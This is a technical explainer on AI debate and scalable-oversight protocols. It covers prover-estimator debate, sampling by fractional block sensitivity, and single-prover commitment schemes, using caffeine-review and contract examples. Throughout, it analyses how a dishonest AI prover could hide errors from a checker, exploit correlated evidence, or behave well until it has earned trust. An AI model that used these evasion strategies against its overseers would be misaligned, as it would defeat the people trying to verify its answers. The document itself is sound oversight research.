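The theorem concerns how Bob's size grows as questions get longer. Fixing ε also fixes q, so 2^(2q) stays constant however long the question is. The rest of the formula grows polynomially, which is what Brown-Cohen and colleagues mean by saying that Bob needs resources comparable to Alice's. The numbers are also upper limits from one method of proof. A neural network that has learned to give good odds on 80 related claims doesn't need to list all the patterns, just as a weather forecaster doesn't. But the theorem doesn't cover such a network, so the evidence that it gives good odds has to come from experiments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou made the first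 attempt to train language models to play this game from start to finish.

### Stability from independent evidence

Brown-Cohen and Irving say that the method needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. The completeness proof relies on stability, but the soundness proof doesn't. Bob can still hold Alice's earnings near zero if she offers an unstable argument for a false claim. But if the only honest argument is unstable, Alice may be right and still earn too little.

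This makes a low payoff safe as long as developers treat it as a sign that the debate has failed, but the answers may still be unsafe to use. UK AISI notes that when debate can't reach any solution to a problem, the theorems provide no guarantees and the debate could output anything.

Alice can also make an argument stable by pooling evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this is possible whenever the smallest claims have enough independent evidence behind them. They adapt John von Neumann's 1950s method for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts, which was to make many copies of each part and take a majority vote. If 33 pieces of evidence each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that most of them are wrong is about two in a billion.

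Suppose instead that all 33 trials used the same faulty marking software. Each one still has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, but when one is wrong they all are, so the majority is also wrong 10 per cent of the time. Another thousand trials with the same software wouldn't help. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a post by a 14-year-old who studies the subject independently, shows how a shared blind spot of this kind can make the construction fail. Checking the trials one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because each is as reliable as it would be if the errors were independent.

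Even a weak correlation between errors can limit how much extra evidence helps. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* shows that if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.01, any amount of evidence averages out errors at most as well as 100 independent pieces. If each piece is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the inequality used in the post allows the majority to be wrong in up to about 0.6 per cent of cases, however many pieces there are. That limit is more than two million times the error rate for a majority of 33 independent pieces.

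Bob's odds don't protect the judge here, because the debate is now about whether most of the evidence supports the claim. Alice can correctly say that it does, and Bob can agree, even when the claim is false and only looks well supported because the evidence shares a flaw. Soundness still holds for the question about the evidence, but it extends to the original claim only if the evidence is independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that queries to the human-judgement oracle can't establish independence. In its research agenda, UK AISI likewise says that a soundness proof may have to assume uncorrelated evidence, and warns that human judges' biases tend to be shared across people and over time.

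The post suggests estimating the correlation from many past debates with the same prover and distrusting the majority if the possible error rate is too high. This partial defence requires a long record of claims whose truth later became known. A dishonest Alice could also behave well until she had built up a good record.

### Does this solve the problem of obfuscated arguments?

Beth Barnes, who first described obfuscated arguments, praised the technical work in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. But she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts. She called the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, "a bit misleading" and expected the next version to have a different one.

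Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on related problems, asked Barnes why she saw so little change. He thought the result should be significant news to most people who knew about the problem, unless they already saw it as a problem only for completeness. Barnes answered that she had always seen it that way. A judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was doing this without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same, and she didn't think the new protocol solved her original examples.

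Suppose Alice makes an honest argument like the ones Barnes and Christiano drew for the physics puzzles, in which each claim depends on ten necessary subclaims, through six levels. A dishonest Bob gives her conclusion a probability of zero and says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, but that he doesn't know which. An honest Bob gave the same estimates about RSA-2048. The dishonest Bob's error on any one subclaim is 0.1, and it shrinks tenfold at each level, to one in a million at the bottom. If the stakes grow fourfold per round, the last stake is about 4,000 times the first, so Alice gains only 0.4 per cent of the first stake for being right.

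Raising the stakes tenfold per round would restore her reward but bring back the original problem. Her guaranteed earnings would be a ten-millionth of the last stake, no better than if Bob picked claims at random.

Irving agreed with Barnes's first comment. He and Brown-Cohen had already written in the post that the paper offers one route to stability but doesn't resolve whether most questions have stable arguments. According to the paper's abstract, the protocol mitigates the problem under certain assumptions. The disagreement is therefore mostly about emphasis. The theorem shows that a liar needn't profit from an argument whose error nobody can find, which was not clear before. The proof doesn't address the empirical question of how often an honest expert has something better to offer than a long chain of necessary steps.

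Barnes also objected that the definition of stability was very strong, because it required the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error among its parts. A revised version of the paper relaxes this by allowing errors to grow at each level by up to a factor ρ, which can now be greater than 1.

Suppose that 60 of 90 trials find that caffeine helps, and that the claim is true if most of the trials find this. At least 15 of the 60, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the claim is wrong at most 4 per cent of the time, even if the errors are correlated in the worst way, so ρ is 4. If the claim needed all 60 to be right, it could be wrong up to 60 per cent of the time, and ρ would be 60.

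| | June 2025 | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors from one level to the next | Must shrink | May grow by up to a factor ρ |
| Honest Alice's guaranteed earnings | (1 − ε)/n | 1/ρ^(d+1) |
| Correct answers at equilibrium | More than 1 − 4ε | More than 1 − 5ε |
| Main factor in Bob's size | 2^(2q) | 2^(3q) |

The revised theorem covers arguments with necessary steps, but Alice earns less as the argument becomes more sensitive. Bob's computation also remains very large. With ten subclaims per level, six levels, ρ = 4, ε = 0.1 and a question of 1,000 bits, the formula gives about 10^25 operations, any of which may be a call to Alice. The whole tree has only a million leaves, so checking them all would be far easier with these numbers.

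Even mostly stable arguments tend to contain a few steps where one mistake makes the whole argument fail. In the caffeine review, Alice has to decide early on that "learning" means final exam performance. If that reading is wrong, evidence about exams won't help. UK AISI expects most real arguments to have at least one such step. The theorems assume that everyone, including Bob, already knows the right answer at these steps, which UK AISI considers unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

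Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked Lean proofs for mathematical claims and prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of noisy evidence. This seems sensible for a literature review that contains some statistics, but it doesn't help with a contract, where every clause is necessary and none is mathematical.

Barnes thinks obfuscation might still be rare. Her recipe for building obfuscated arguments may not work for every claim, and the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she doubts that a good argument always exists, and gives the example of a model that has learned to translate a language without any translated texts. She would like a protocol that could detect when an argument follows the debaters' own understanding closely enough for them to know which part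 to suspect. Such a protocol could accept some long, fragile arguments that prover-estimator debate has to reject.

Pfau proposed a test of how often stable arguments can be found. The debaters see a textbook proof that the judge can't see, and argue about whether it uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater can describe a different proof that is correct, so the honest one has to argue about which proof is more natural or usual. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

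## When are a few checks enough to trust the whole?

Prover-estimator debate rewards an honest Alice well only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. In October 2026 Li and colleagues published another protocol for stable arguments. In it, Bob picks the next subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, instead of estimating probabilities. If Alice's answer is false, he has a guaranteed minimum chance of reaching a step that a person can see is wrong. That minimum depends on the structure of the argument, and Bob can calculate it before anybody checks a step.

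### Three arguments with 99 parts

Suppose both sides agree to settle the caffeine question by a majority of 99 trials. The answer is "yes" if at least 50 of them are sound and found a benefit. Alice says 66 qualify. If the true answer is "no", at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob may not know which ones, but if he picks one of the 66 at random, he finds a false claim with probability at least 17/66, or about 26 per cent. With 16 such picks, he would find at least one with probability 99 per cent.

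Suppose only Alice's margin changes, and she now says that exactly 50 trials support her. The rule for reaching the conclusion is the same, but a single false claim is now enough to destroy her majority, and checking one claim at random may have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it.

In the third argument, Alice defends a contract with 99 clauses, all of which must be sound. Again, one false claim is enough to make her conclusion wrong, and Bob's chance of picking it may be as low as 1 in 99.

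### Fractional block sensitivity

In each case, Bob's guaranteed chance is 1 divided by a number called the fractional block sensitivity, or sensitivity for short. Two teams introduced it independently while studying how many bits of an input an algorithm has to read, according to Kulkarni and Tal's *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* (2013).

A rule turns Alice's answers to the subclaims into a conclusion. A block is any set of these answers, and it is sensitive if reversing every answer in it at once would reverse the conclusion. When Alice claims 66 trials, any 17 of them form a sensitive block. Ordinary block sensitivity is the largest number of non-overlapping sensitive blocks. Here it is three, because three blocks of 17 use 51 trials and leave only 15, too few for a fourth.

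The fractional version allows blocks to overlap. Each sensitive block B gets a weight w_B, and ρ is the solution to this linear program:

*Maximise the sum of all w_B, where no w_B is negative and, for each answer i, the weights of the blocks containing i add up to at most 1.*

For the 66 trials, it is best to give every block of 17 the same weight and raise that weight until each trial reaches its limit of 1. Since each block contains 17 trials, the total is 66/17, or about 3.88. Li and colleagues get 4 because they use exact fractions, with two thirds in favour and one sixth to overturn. For the narrow majority, each of the 50 claims is a sensitive block by itself, so ρ is 50. For the contract, ρ is 99.

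The weights describe the best way for a liar to hide her errors. If Alice chose a block at random in proportion to its weight and lied about everything in it, the conclusion would always be wrong, but each claim would be false with probability at most 1/ρ. So with a high ρ, she can spread her errors thinly. In their revised paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an argument is stable with factor ρ exactly when its sensitivity at each split is at most ρ.

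Every linear program has a counterpart, called its dual, which here describes the checker's side. Each answer i gets a weight t_i:

*Minimise the sum of all t_i, where no t_i is negative and, for each sensitive block, the weights of the answers in it add up to at least 1.*

The weight t_i is the share of attention that answer i deserves. Each of the 66 trials gets a weight of 1/17, so the weights of any 17 of them add up to 1. The other 33 trials get a weight of 0. The total is again 66/17. By a standard theorem, the two programs always have the same optimal value.

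Bob picks each subclaim with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight, ρ. Any set of errors that reverses the conclusion has a combined weight of at least 1, so he picks one of the errors with probability at least 1/ρ. The liar's weights show that no other way of picking a single subclaim can guarantee a higher probability. Aaronson's *Quantum Certificate Complexity* analyses a similar contest as a game in which one player chooses a bit to read and the other chooses a false input, hoping that bit won't expose it.

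Certainty takes many more checks, since someone would have to confirm 50 of the 66 trials to be sure that Alice has her majority. Kulkarni and Tal note that the sensitivity always lies between ordinary block sensitivity and the number of answers needed for certainty, here between 3 and 50.

### When some steps matter more than others

Few real arguments rest on a majority alone. The caffeine review also depends on the decision that "learning" means final exam performance. Adding this step to the 66 trials raises the sensitivity by exactly 1, to 4.88. Bob now picks the definition about 20 per cent of the time and each of the 66 trials about 1.2 per cent of the time. Whatever makes the conclusion wrong, he has at least a 20 per cent chance of picking a step with an error.

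Picking evenly from all 100 claims would find a bad definition only 1 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues' condition has the advantage of allowing unequal weights, so the definition can be picked more often. Chen and colleagues use a condition for spot-checking that requires the conclusion to survive changes to any small fraction of the answers. Li and colleagues show that this is a special case of their own condition, with equal weights.

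Each further step of this kind adds another 1 to the sensitivity. With ten of them the sensitivity is 13.88, which is still manageable. An argument can therefore contain crucial steps, as long as it has only a few at each level.

The sensitivity can also differ greatly between claiming that something is true and claiming that it is false. To show that a contract is faulty, Alice needs only one bad clause. If the contract is sound, her claim about whichever clause she picks is false, so Bob puts all his weight on that clause and ρ is 1. Certifying a chain of necessary steps by sampling therefore takes many checks, but refuting it takes few, provided that Alice knows which step fails.

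### The protocol

Before the debate, the two sides agree on a limit ρ, a number of levels d and a rule for combining answers. Alice answers the main question, and then each level goes like this:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and says whether each is true. If her answers don't imply what she said about the claim itself, she loses.
2. Bob solves the dual program for her answers. If the sensitivity is above ρ, she loses.
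3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using the probabilities from the dual, and the debate moves on to that subclaim.

At the bottom, a person answers the remaining question. Alice wins if her answer agrees with the person's, and Bob wins if it doesn't.

If the main answer is true and Alice knows a tree whose splits each have sensitivity at most ρ and whose subclaims she can answer, she always wins, whichever subclaims Bob picks.

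Now suppose that the claim under discussion is false but Alice passes both checks. Let B be the set of subclaims she has answered wrongly. If she had answered all of them correctly, the rule would have given the opposite verdict on the claim. Reversing her answers in B therefore reverses the conclusion, so B is a sensitive block. Its weights add up to at least 1, and all the weights together add up to at most ρ, so

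P(Bob picks a subclaim in B) = (sum of t_i in B) / (sum of all t_i) ≥ 1/ρ.

If he does, the next level also starts from a false claim. Over d levels, the chance that he picks a false claim every time is at least (1/ρ)^d. In that case, the debate ends at a leaf where the person contradicts Alice. If she fails a check along the way, she loses sooner.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, one run catches a false answer with probability at least 1/64. An honest Alice never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject her answer. The chance that 293 runs all miss a false answer is at most (63/64)^293, or about 1 per cent. If each claim splits into 99, the whole tree has 99^3, or 970,299, leaves. At a minute per leaf, a person could check 293 leaves in about five hours, while the whole tree would take about eight working years.

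The next table compares the three arguments, assuming that every split in a three-level tree has the same form.

| Argument | Errors needed to reverse it | Sensitivity | Runs needed to catch a lie with 99 per cent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99, with 66 in favour | 17 | About 4 | 293 |
| Majority of 99, with 50 in favour | 1 | 50 | About 576,000 |
| All 99 must hold | 1 | 99 | About 4.5 million |

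For the last argument, sampling would take a person more than four times as much effort as reading all 970,299 leaves.

Alice has more to do than the judge. In each run she answers 99 subclaims at each of three levels, or about 87,000 answers over 293 runs. She also has to be right about all of them, including those Bob never picks, since one wrong answer could make her lose a debate she deserves to win.

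The proof relies on people recognising a valid split, one where correct answers to the subclaims would give the correct answer to the claim. If Alice left out 60 trials that found no benefit, Bob could confirm every trial on her list and the conclusion would still be wrong. Li and colleagues assume that an invalid split like this is easy to spot and that Alice loses immediately for offering it. In a literature review, spotting it may be one of the harder judgements in the debate.

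The person who checks the leaves also has to be reliable. If they misjudge one leaf in a hundred, an honest Alice loses about three of her 293 runs and has only a 5 per cent chance of winning them all. A liar would lose at least seven on average. The judge could still tell the two apart by allowing a few losses, but would need more runs to be as confident.

### Can a cleverer method need fewer checks?

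Li and colleagues prove that no method can do much better for a fixed tree. They assume that every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ when all the subclaims are answered correctly, and they treat Bob and the judge as a single checker. This checker sees the whole tree and can question Alice without limit, but can put at most m questions to the human-judgement oracle. For any such checker, some set of wrong leaves would reverse the conclusion but change the checker's chance of accepting it by at most m/ρ^d.

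The proof constructs a lie that the checker is unlikely to notice:

1. Start with a tree in which everything is correct, and work out how likely the checker is to ask about each leaf. These probabilities add up to at most m.
2. Spread errors over the leaves as thinly as possible while still reversing the conclusion. If the sensitivity of the whole tree is R, each leaf has to be wrong with probability at most 1/R. On average, then, at most m/R of the checker's questions fall on wrong leaves, so at least one set of errors attracts no more than that.
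3. Make exactly those leaves wrong, and let Alice say everything she would have said if they were right. The checker notices nothing until it asks about one of them, which happens with probability at most m/R.
4. Show that R is at least ρ^d. At the top split, the liar can choose subclaims that attract at most 1/ρ of the checker's attention. Inside each of those, she can again choose subclaims that attract at most 1/ρ of what is left, and so on down the tree.

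A checker who is right with probability at least 1 − ε in both cases therefore needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d questions. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and 99 per cent reliability, the minimum is 63 questions, while the protocol asks 293. In a three-level chain with 970,299 leaves, a checker who asks 1,000 questions can miss the one false leaf 99.9 per cent of the time.

The third step also explains why cross-examination doesn't help here. Alice and her copies can answer every question as though her original tree were true, so the only evidence against her is in the human answers. Aaronson credits Raz and colleagues with a similar earlier result, that a checker who already has the claimed input saves no queries by questioning the prover further.

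The multiplication in the fourth step was also partly known. Li and colleagues say that the theory in Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013), *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*, gives the same ρ^d scale when the leaves are independent. Li and colleagues add a version for debate, where the checker has already seen the tree and can choose each question based on earlier answers.

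The bound is consistent with the 2023 protocol, in which the judge needs only one human answer however long the justification is, because the bound counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's. Bob's predictions of what a person would say count as questions, and in the 2023 protocol he makes one for every step. Li and colleagues note that the same method would work on their trees, with one question to a person and about q^d steps of computation.

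For a tree with 970,299 leaves, going through the leaves one by one is probably the better method, since an AI system can make a million predictions. A tree with ten levels would have about 9 × 10^19 leaves, far too many for that method. Sampling with ρ = 4 would take about 4.8 million runs, which is still a great deal of human time. But if Bob predicts people's answers well, he could play most of the runs against his own predictions and bring a person only a leaf that he expects Alice to get wrong.

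The bound limits the number of questions, not computing time, so it would hold even if P equalled NP. Guan and colleagues mention AI-discovered results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but these don't affect the bound because it doesn't rely on that hypothesis.

### What the bound leaves open

The bound assumes that each leaf is a different question. If all 99 parts of a contract depended only on whether "delivery" means dispatch or arrival, one answer would settle them all, but the sensitivity of the split would still be 99. Real arguments often reuse a definition or a data source, so the bound can overstate the work needed to check them.

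The proof's other assumption is that human judgement is a black box, so the liar can change any set of human answers without affecting the rest. Real answers are correlated. A reviewer who has accepted 98 clauses written from one template will very likely accept the 99th. A method that exploited such patterns could need fewer questions, though nobody has yet shown how to do this safely for human judgement. Classical interactive proofs get much stronger results by using the code of the computation they check, but Li and colleagues think this is implausible for people because it would essentially require reading the code of human judgement.

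They suggest another way around the bound, which is to exploit Alice's limited computing power. The liar in the proof can say anything, but a real Alice may be unable to lie consistently about things she doesn't know. Brown-Cohen and Irving tried to use this weakness in 2024 by planting questions.

The theorem also concerns one tree at a time, and a different tree for the same conclusion may be easier to check. Suppose Alice says that RSA-2048 isn't prime. If she supports this with a primality test, she relies on about two thousand squarings, all of which must be right. If she knew the two prime factors, she could support it with a single multiplication.

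### Is this better than prover-estimator debate?

Both methods handle the same stable arguments, but their guarantees differ. Prover-estimator debate offers one only on average over many questions, whereas in the new protocol 293 runs about caffeine give a verdict about caffeine. As recently as July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote in the revised version of their paper that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary. For stable arguments at least, the October protocol manages without one. (The two papers share four authors.)

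The incentives are also simpler. Prover-estimator debate relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, where Bob's reply can depend on Alice's strategy in complicated ways. Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy in the new protocol, because Alice does best by answering truthfully whatever Bob does. Bob can also use the same sampling method against every Alice. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable and tractable, but their paper contains no training experiments.

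Bob needs far less computation when the rule is simple. With 99 subclaims, the main factor in the prover-estimator bound is 2^297, or about 10^89, but under a majority rule Bob only has to divide 66 by 17. An irregular rule would be harder for him, because 99 answers can form up to 2^99 blocks and the dual program has a condition for every sensitive block. Developers would probably have to keep the rules simple.

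Bob also no longer needs to know anything about caffeine or whether any subclaim is true. He only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims. This protects him from obfuscated arguments, but it also wastes any knowledge he does have. If he knows that the data from trial 212 are fabricated, each random pick has only a 1 in 66 chance of landing on that trial. Since an honest Alice wins whichever subclaim he picks, developers could let him pick a subclaim he knows is flawed and sample at random only when he doesn't know of one.

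### Pooled evidence and long deductions

Alice argues that RSA-2048 is prime by claiming that each of ten intervals contains no factor. Her argument has a sensitivity of 10, so with a limit of 4 she loses in the first round. But an honest debater whose argument has ten necessary parts would lose in the same round, so most of the honest trees that Barnes and Christiano drew for the physics puzzles would fail too. Li and colleagues are suspicious of arguments that depend on a single fuzzy judgement. That is a good reason to distrust a literature review decided by a majority of one, but it is less convincing for a contract, where all the clauses are necessary.

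Raising the limit to 10 would allow these arguments, but sampling would be no better than guessing. With 308 levels, Bob's guaranteed chance of exposing the claim about RSA-2048 would be 1 in 10^308.

Cutting a chain into smaller pieces doesn't help either. If a deduction of a million steps is halved repeatedly for 20 levels, each split has a sensitivity ρ of only 2, but these multiply to 2^20, slightly more than a million, so sampling saves no checks. The saving depends on how far ρ falls below the number of subclaims. A majority of 99 subclaims with a comfortable margin has a sensitivity of 4, and each level of the tree multiplies that saving.

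Even pooled evidence requires far more checking when the argument is deep. With ρ = 4, ρ^d is 64 for three levels, about a million for ten and about a trillion for twenty. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about prover-estimator debate, Beth Barnes said that stability and compactness trade off against each other, and that what matters is how quickly the judge gains evidence about who is lying. The quantity ρ^d measures this. Sampling is best suited to arguments that rest on many sources at each level and reach a checkable question within a few levels.

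Someone or something has to check every line of a long deduction. This is easy when the lines are mechanical, because a computer can check an entire formal proof without sampling. A contract is harder, since every clause is necessary and only people can say whether a clause is acceptable. A person can read all the clauses if there are 99, but not if there are a million. Sampling can't certify the longer contract either, so the judge has to rely on a Bob who can predict a person's verdict on every clause.

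## Can a justification be verified without an opposing AI?

A judge who has no reliable Bob can only question Alice. Theorists have studied this situation since 1985, when Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced interactive proofs. In these, a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier, who can toss coins and ask follow-up questions. An honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim. If the claim is false, no prover has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier, however much computing power she has.

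Adi Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE (1992) shows that one prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, using polynomially many messages. Debate reaches the same class with two competing provers.

### How algebra replaces the opponent

The proof turns logic into arithmetic. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then "a and b" becomes ab, "not a" becomes 1 − a, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. The arithmetic version agrees with the logical one on 0 and 1, but it also has a value for other numbers, such as 10.

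Suppose Alice claims that all four ways of setting x and y make "x or y" true. Only three do, because "x or y" is false when x and y are both false. The judge keeps only remainders after dividing by the prime 97.

1. Alice gives a formula in x for the sum of x + y − xy over y = 0 and y = 1. The true formula is x + 1, whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3. She needs them to add up to 4, so she gives a false one, such as 2x + 1.
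2. The judge picks a random value for x, say 10. Alice's formula gives 21 and the true one gives 11. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so at most one value of x in 97 would have hidden her lie.
3. Alice now has to defend 21. With x = 10, the expression is 10 − 9y, whose values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 11. She has to lie again, perhaps with 10 + y, whose values add up to 21.
4. The judge picks a random y, say 7, and works out 10 + 7 − 70 himself. That is −53, or 44 after adding 97. Alice's formula gives 17, so she loses.

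A formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 rows to count, but this procedure takes only 100 rounds and one calculation at the end. With a large enough prime, the chance that Alice gets away with a false claim is negligible. In the debate about counting primes, Bob had to know which half contained the error. Here a random number is enough, because a false polynomial gives the wrong value at almost every point. Shamir extended the method from counting to formulas that alternate "there exists" with "for all".

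### Why the algebra fails for human judgements

The last step requires the judge to evaluate the formula at x = 10 and y = 7. Suppose part of the formula is a rater's verdict on a trial, and x and y are binary digits of the trial's number. Binary digits can only be 0 or 1, so no trial matches these values and the rater has nothing to judge. The judge can't replace the rater with a polynomial either, because nobody can write human judgement out as a circuit.

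A result relativises if it stays true when everybody involved can query a black box, called an oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. In *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) proved that for almost all oracles, a single prover can't prove every answer to a PSPACE problem, or even every "no" answer to an NP problem. For example, Alice might claim that raters would reject every one of 2^100 possible review plans. The judge can ask about only a few of them, and an acceptable plan could be anywhere among the rest, whereas in a debate Bob could name it.

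Debate does relativise, because the judge in the Formula Game only evaluates the formula at 0s and 1s. Geoffrey Irving and his colleagues at UK AISI concluded in June 2025 that an interactive proof result has to relativise to matter for AI safety, a claim that Chen and colleagues quote. The argument is that safety methods rely on people, and people behave like oracles, since we can ask them questions but can't inspect or rewrite the computation behind their answers. The requirement is a rule of thumb. It doesn't apply where a program can do the judge's checking, and it might not apply to a method that exploited the structure of human judgement.

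### One prover can't certify every computation

Cryptographers can prove long computations with very short messages, usually by assuming that the prover's computing power is limited. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, asked whether such proofs could cover computations that query a random oracle, a black box whose answers are random but fixed (ROM means "random oracle model"). They proved that for some computations of t steps, no single-prover method works if the verifier's number of queries grows more slowly than t.

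For example, suppose a contract has a million clauses and reviewers would reject exactly one of them. Alice pretends that they would accept it, and otherwise acts as an honest prover would with a sound contract. The verifier can detect this only by asking about that clause, and 1,000 questions have at most a 0.1 per cent chance of including it. If a competent Bob points out the clause, the verifier needs to ask only one question.

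Li and colleagues' bound on black-box checking relies on a similar lie, and they suggest getting around the bound by exploiting Alice's limited computing power. The theorem about random oracles shows that this doesn't work when Alice knows what the reviewers would say. She can lie by changing a single answer and then following the honest strategy, which takes no more computation than telling the truth. Her limits might still matter when she doesn't know what the reviewers would say.

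Barbara and colleagues also proved that, for some problems where the prover has to supply the plan, the prover's messages must be roughly as long as the plan itself, even if the verifier can ask polynomially many questions.

### Committing to a record and spot-checking it

Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on having two equally able debaters, one of them truthful. In their July 2026 paper, they therefore remove the opposing debater, Bob, and make assumptions about the computation or the oracle instead. They accept that a single prover can't handle every case, and look for cases that one can.

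The first assumption is that the computation is ε-robust, meaning its output stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. If a wrong answer changes which questions come later, the oracle still answers the new questions correctly, except where those answers are also among the errors. So in the caffeine review, wrongly excluding one trial doesn't count as an error in every later step that would have used it.

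A judge can't just pick random questions and ask Alice for her answers. She could compute a false conclusion from false judgements, then give the correct judgement whenever the judge asked about one. She therefore has to commit to all her answers before she knows which ones the judge will check:

1. Alice carries out the plan and lists every question with its answer. She hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until one short string is left. She sends this string, the root of a hash tree, to the judge.
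2. She proves to the judge that she has a list which matches the root, and that the plan gives the answer "yes" if the answers on the list are used. For this she uses a protocol that Joe Kilian published in 1992, whose messages stay short however long the list is.
3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random. Alice reveals them, together with the hashes that connect each one to the root.
4. The judge puts those questions to a person and accepts only if every answer agrees with Alice's.

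For 20,000 judgements, the tree has 15 levels, so Alice needs only about 15 hashes to prove that an entry is in it. To change an entry afterwards, she would have to find two inputs with the same hash, which is infeasible for a good hash function.

The protocol separates the logic from the judgements. Cryptography can check whether the conclusion follows from the listed answers, because that check is purely mechanical. A person only has to judge whether the answers are right, and robustness means that checking a sample of them is enough.

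With ε = 0.01, the judge asks 2/0.01 = 200 questions. If more than 1 per cent of the answers are wrong, the chance that all 200 checks miss them is below 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent takes 459 questions, which is under eight hours' work at a minute each. Checking the whole caffeine review at the same rate would take 333 hours. A review with a million judgements would need the same number of questions.

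An honest Alice has to predict people very accurately to pass. If 99.9 per cent of her predictions are right, she has only about a 63 per cent chance of agreeing with the person on all 459 questions. The judge could allow a few mismatches, but would then need to ask more questions to be equally sure of catching a liar. Even when Alice passes, as many as 200 of the 20,000 judgements may be wrong.

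### What the protocols cost

Chen and colleagues give four protocols. In the table, ℓ is the number of human judgements, n is the length of the question, and D is the depth of the computation (its longest chain of dependent steps). The variable d is the number of levels of judgements that depend on earlier ones, and the chance of error is 2^−σ. The table's figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

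| Setting | Works against | Questions to the oracle | Rounds | Judge's computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, no judgement depends on another | Any prover | σ/ε | D | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Robust, judgements may depend on earlier ones | Any prover | σd/ε | dD | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Robust, with cryptography | Provers with limited computing power | 1/ε | Constant | 1/ε + n |
| Low-degree oracle, with cryptography | Provers with limited computing power | 1 | Close to constant | n |

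The hash-tree protocol is in the third row. The first two protocols don't rely on any cryptographic assumption, so they would still work if an AI learned to break hash functions, but they require more work from the judge's computer and more rounds.

In these two protocols, Alice keeps the list herself, and the judge tests whether it is close to one that would lead to "yes". When later questions depend on earlier answers, she could switch between slightly different lists. Chen and colleagues prevent this by making her send a checksum of each level at the start. The checksum is a summary that differs between nearby lists.

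### How robustness relates to sensitivity

Li and colleagues' condition for sampling is that the conclusion has low fractional block sensitivity. They show in a footnote that every ε-robust conclusion meets this condition. They give each of the ℓ answers a weight of 1/(εℓ). Reversing the conclusion takes more than εℓ wrong answers, so the weights of those answers add up to more than 1, which satisfies the dual program. The weights of all ℓ answers add up to 1/ε, so the sensitivity is at most 1/ε, or 100 when ε = 0.01.

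The actual sensitivity can be lower than the bound. When 66 of 99 trials support caffeine, 16 errors can't remove the majority, so ε is 16/99 and the bound is about 6.2. The actual sensitivity is 3.88, because a checker can ignore the 33 trials that Alice doesn't rely on.

Low sensitivity doesn't guarantee robustness, though. Adding the definition of "learning" to the review leaves the sensitivity low, but a single wrong answer can then reverse the conclusion. A judge who picks entries evenly will probably miss that answer.

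Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. As with pooled evidence in prover-estimator debate, this works only if the errors are largely independent. The contract is a harder case, because asking ten reviewers about each clause protects against careless reviewers, but a clause that is really defective is still only one in a million.

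The two methods also differ in what the judge must know beforehand. Chen and colleagues' judge has the whole plan but is too weak to carry it out, whereas in Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice can choose how to split each claim during the debate. Chen and colleagues leave open how one prover could convince a judge who doesn't know how to do the task at all, which is the situation scalable oversight most needs to handle. They also leave open which realistic tasks are robust, and their paper contains no experiments.

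### When one question is enough

The fourth protocol assumes, instead of robustness, that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial that the judge can query at any point, including points that don't correspond to any ordinary question.

Alice commits to two polynomials, G and F. G encodes her questions to the oracle, so that G(1) is the first question and G(2) the second, and F encodes the answers in the same way. She proves that the computation accepts with these questions and answers. The judge then picks a random point u, asks Alice for G(u) and F(u), and queries the oracle once to check that its answer to G(u) is F(u).

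If even one of a million answers is false, F differs from the true polynomial of answers. Two different polynomials can agree at no more points than their degree. With a million questions and an oracle of degree 100, they agree at no more than 100 million of at least 2^128 points, so the random check misses the false answer with probability below 10^−30.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which relies on two oracles that differ in only one place. Barbara and colleagues point out that two low-degree polynomials can't differ in only one place. But the protocol needs a cryptographic assumption about lattices and someone trustworthy to answer queries at the extra points.

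A standard construction turns any database into a low-degree polynomial, so an honest host could offer this service for the trial records in the caffeine review. No host could offer it for the question of whether trial 212 has a clear flaw, because a person can't answer at the extra points. Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. If such a model could learn human judgement in some narrow area, one prover might be enough there, but nobody has shown that such an area exists.

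### Proofs that a computer can check

Some justifications contain no human judgements. In a formal proof, each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a program can check every line and the judge needs neither Bob nor a sample. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a proof in Lean.

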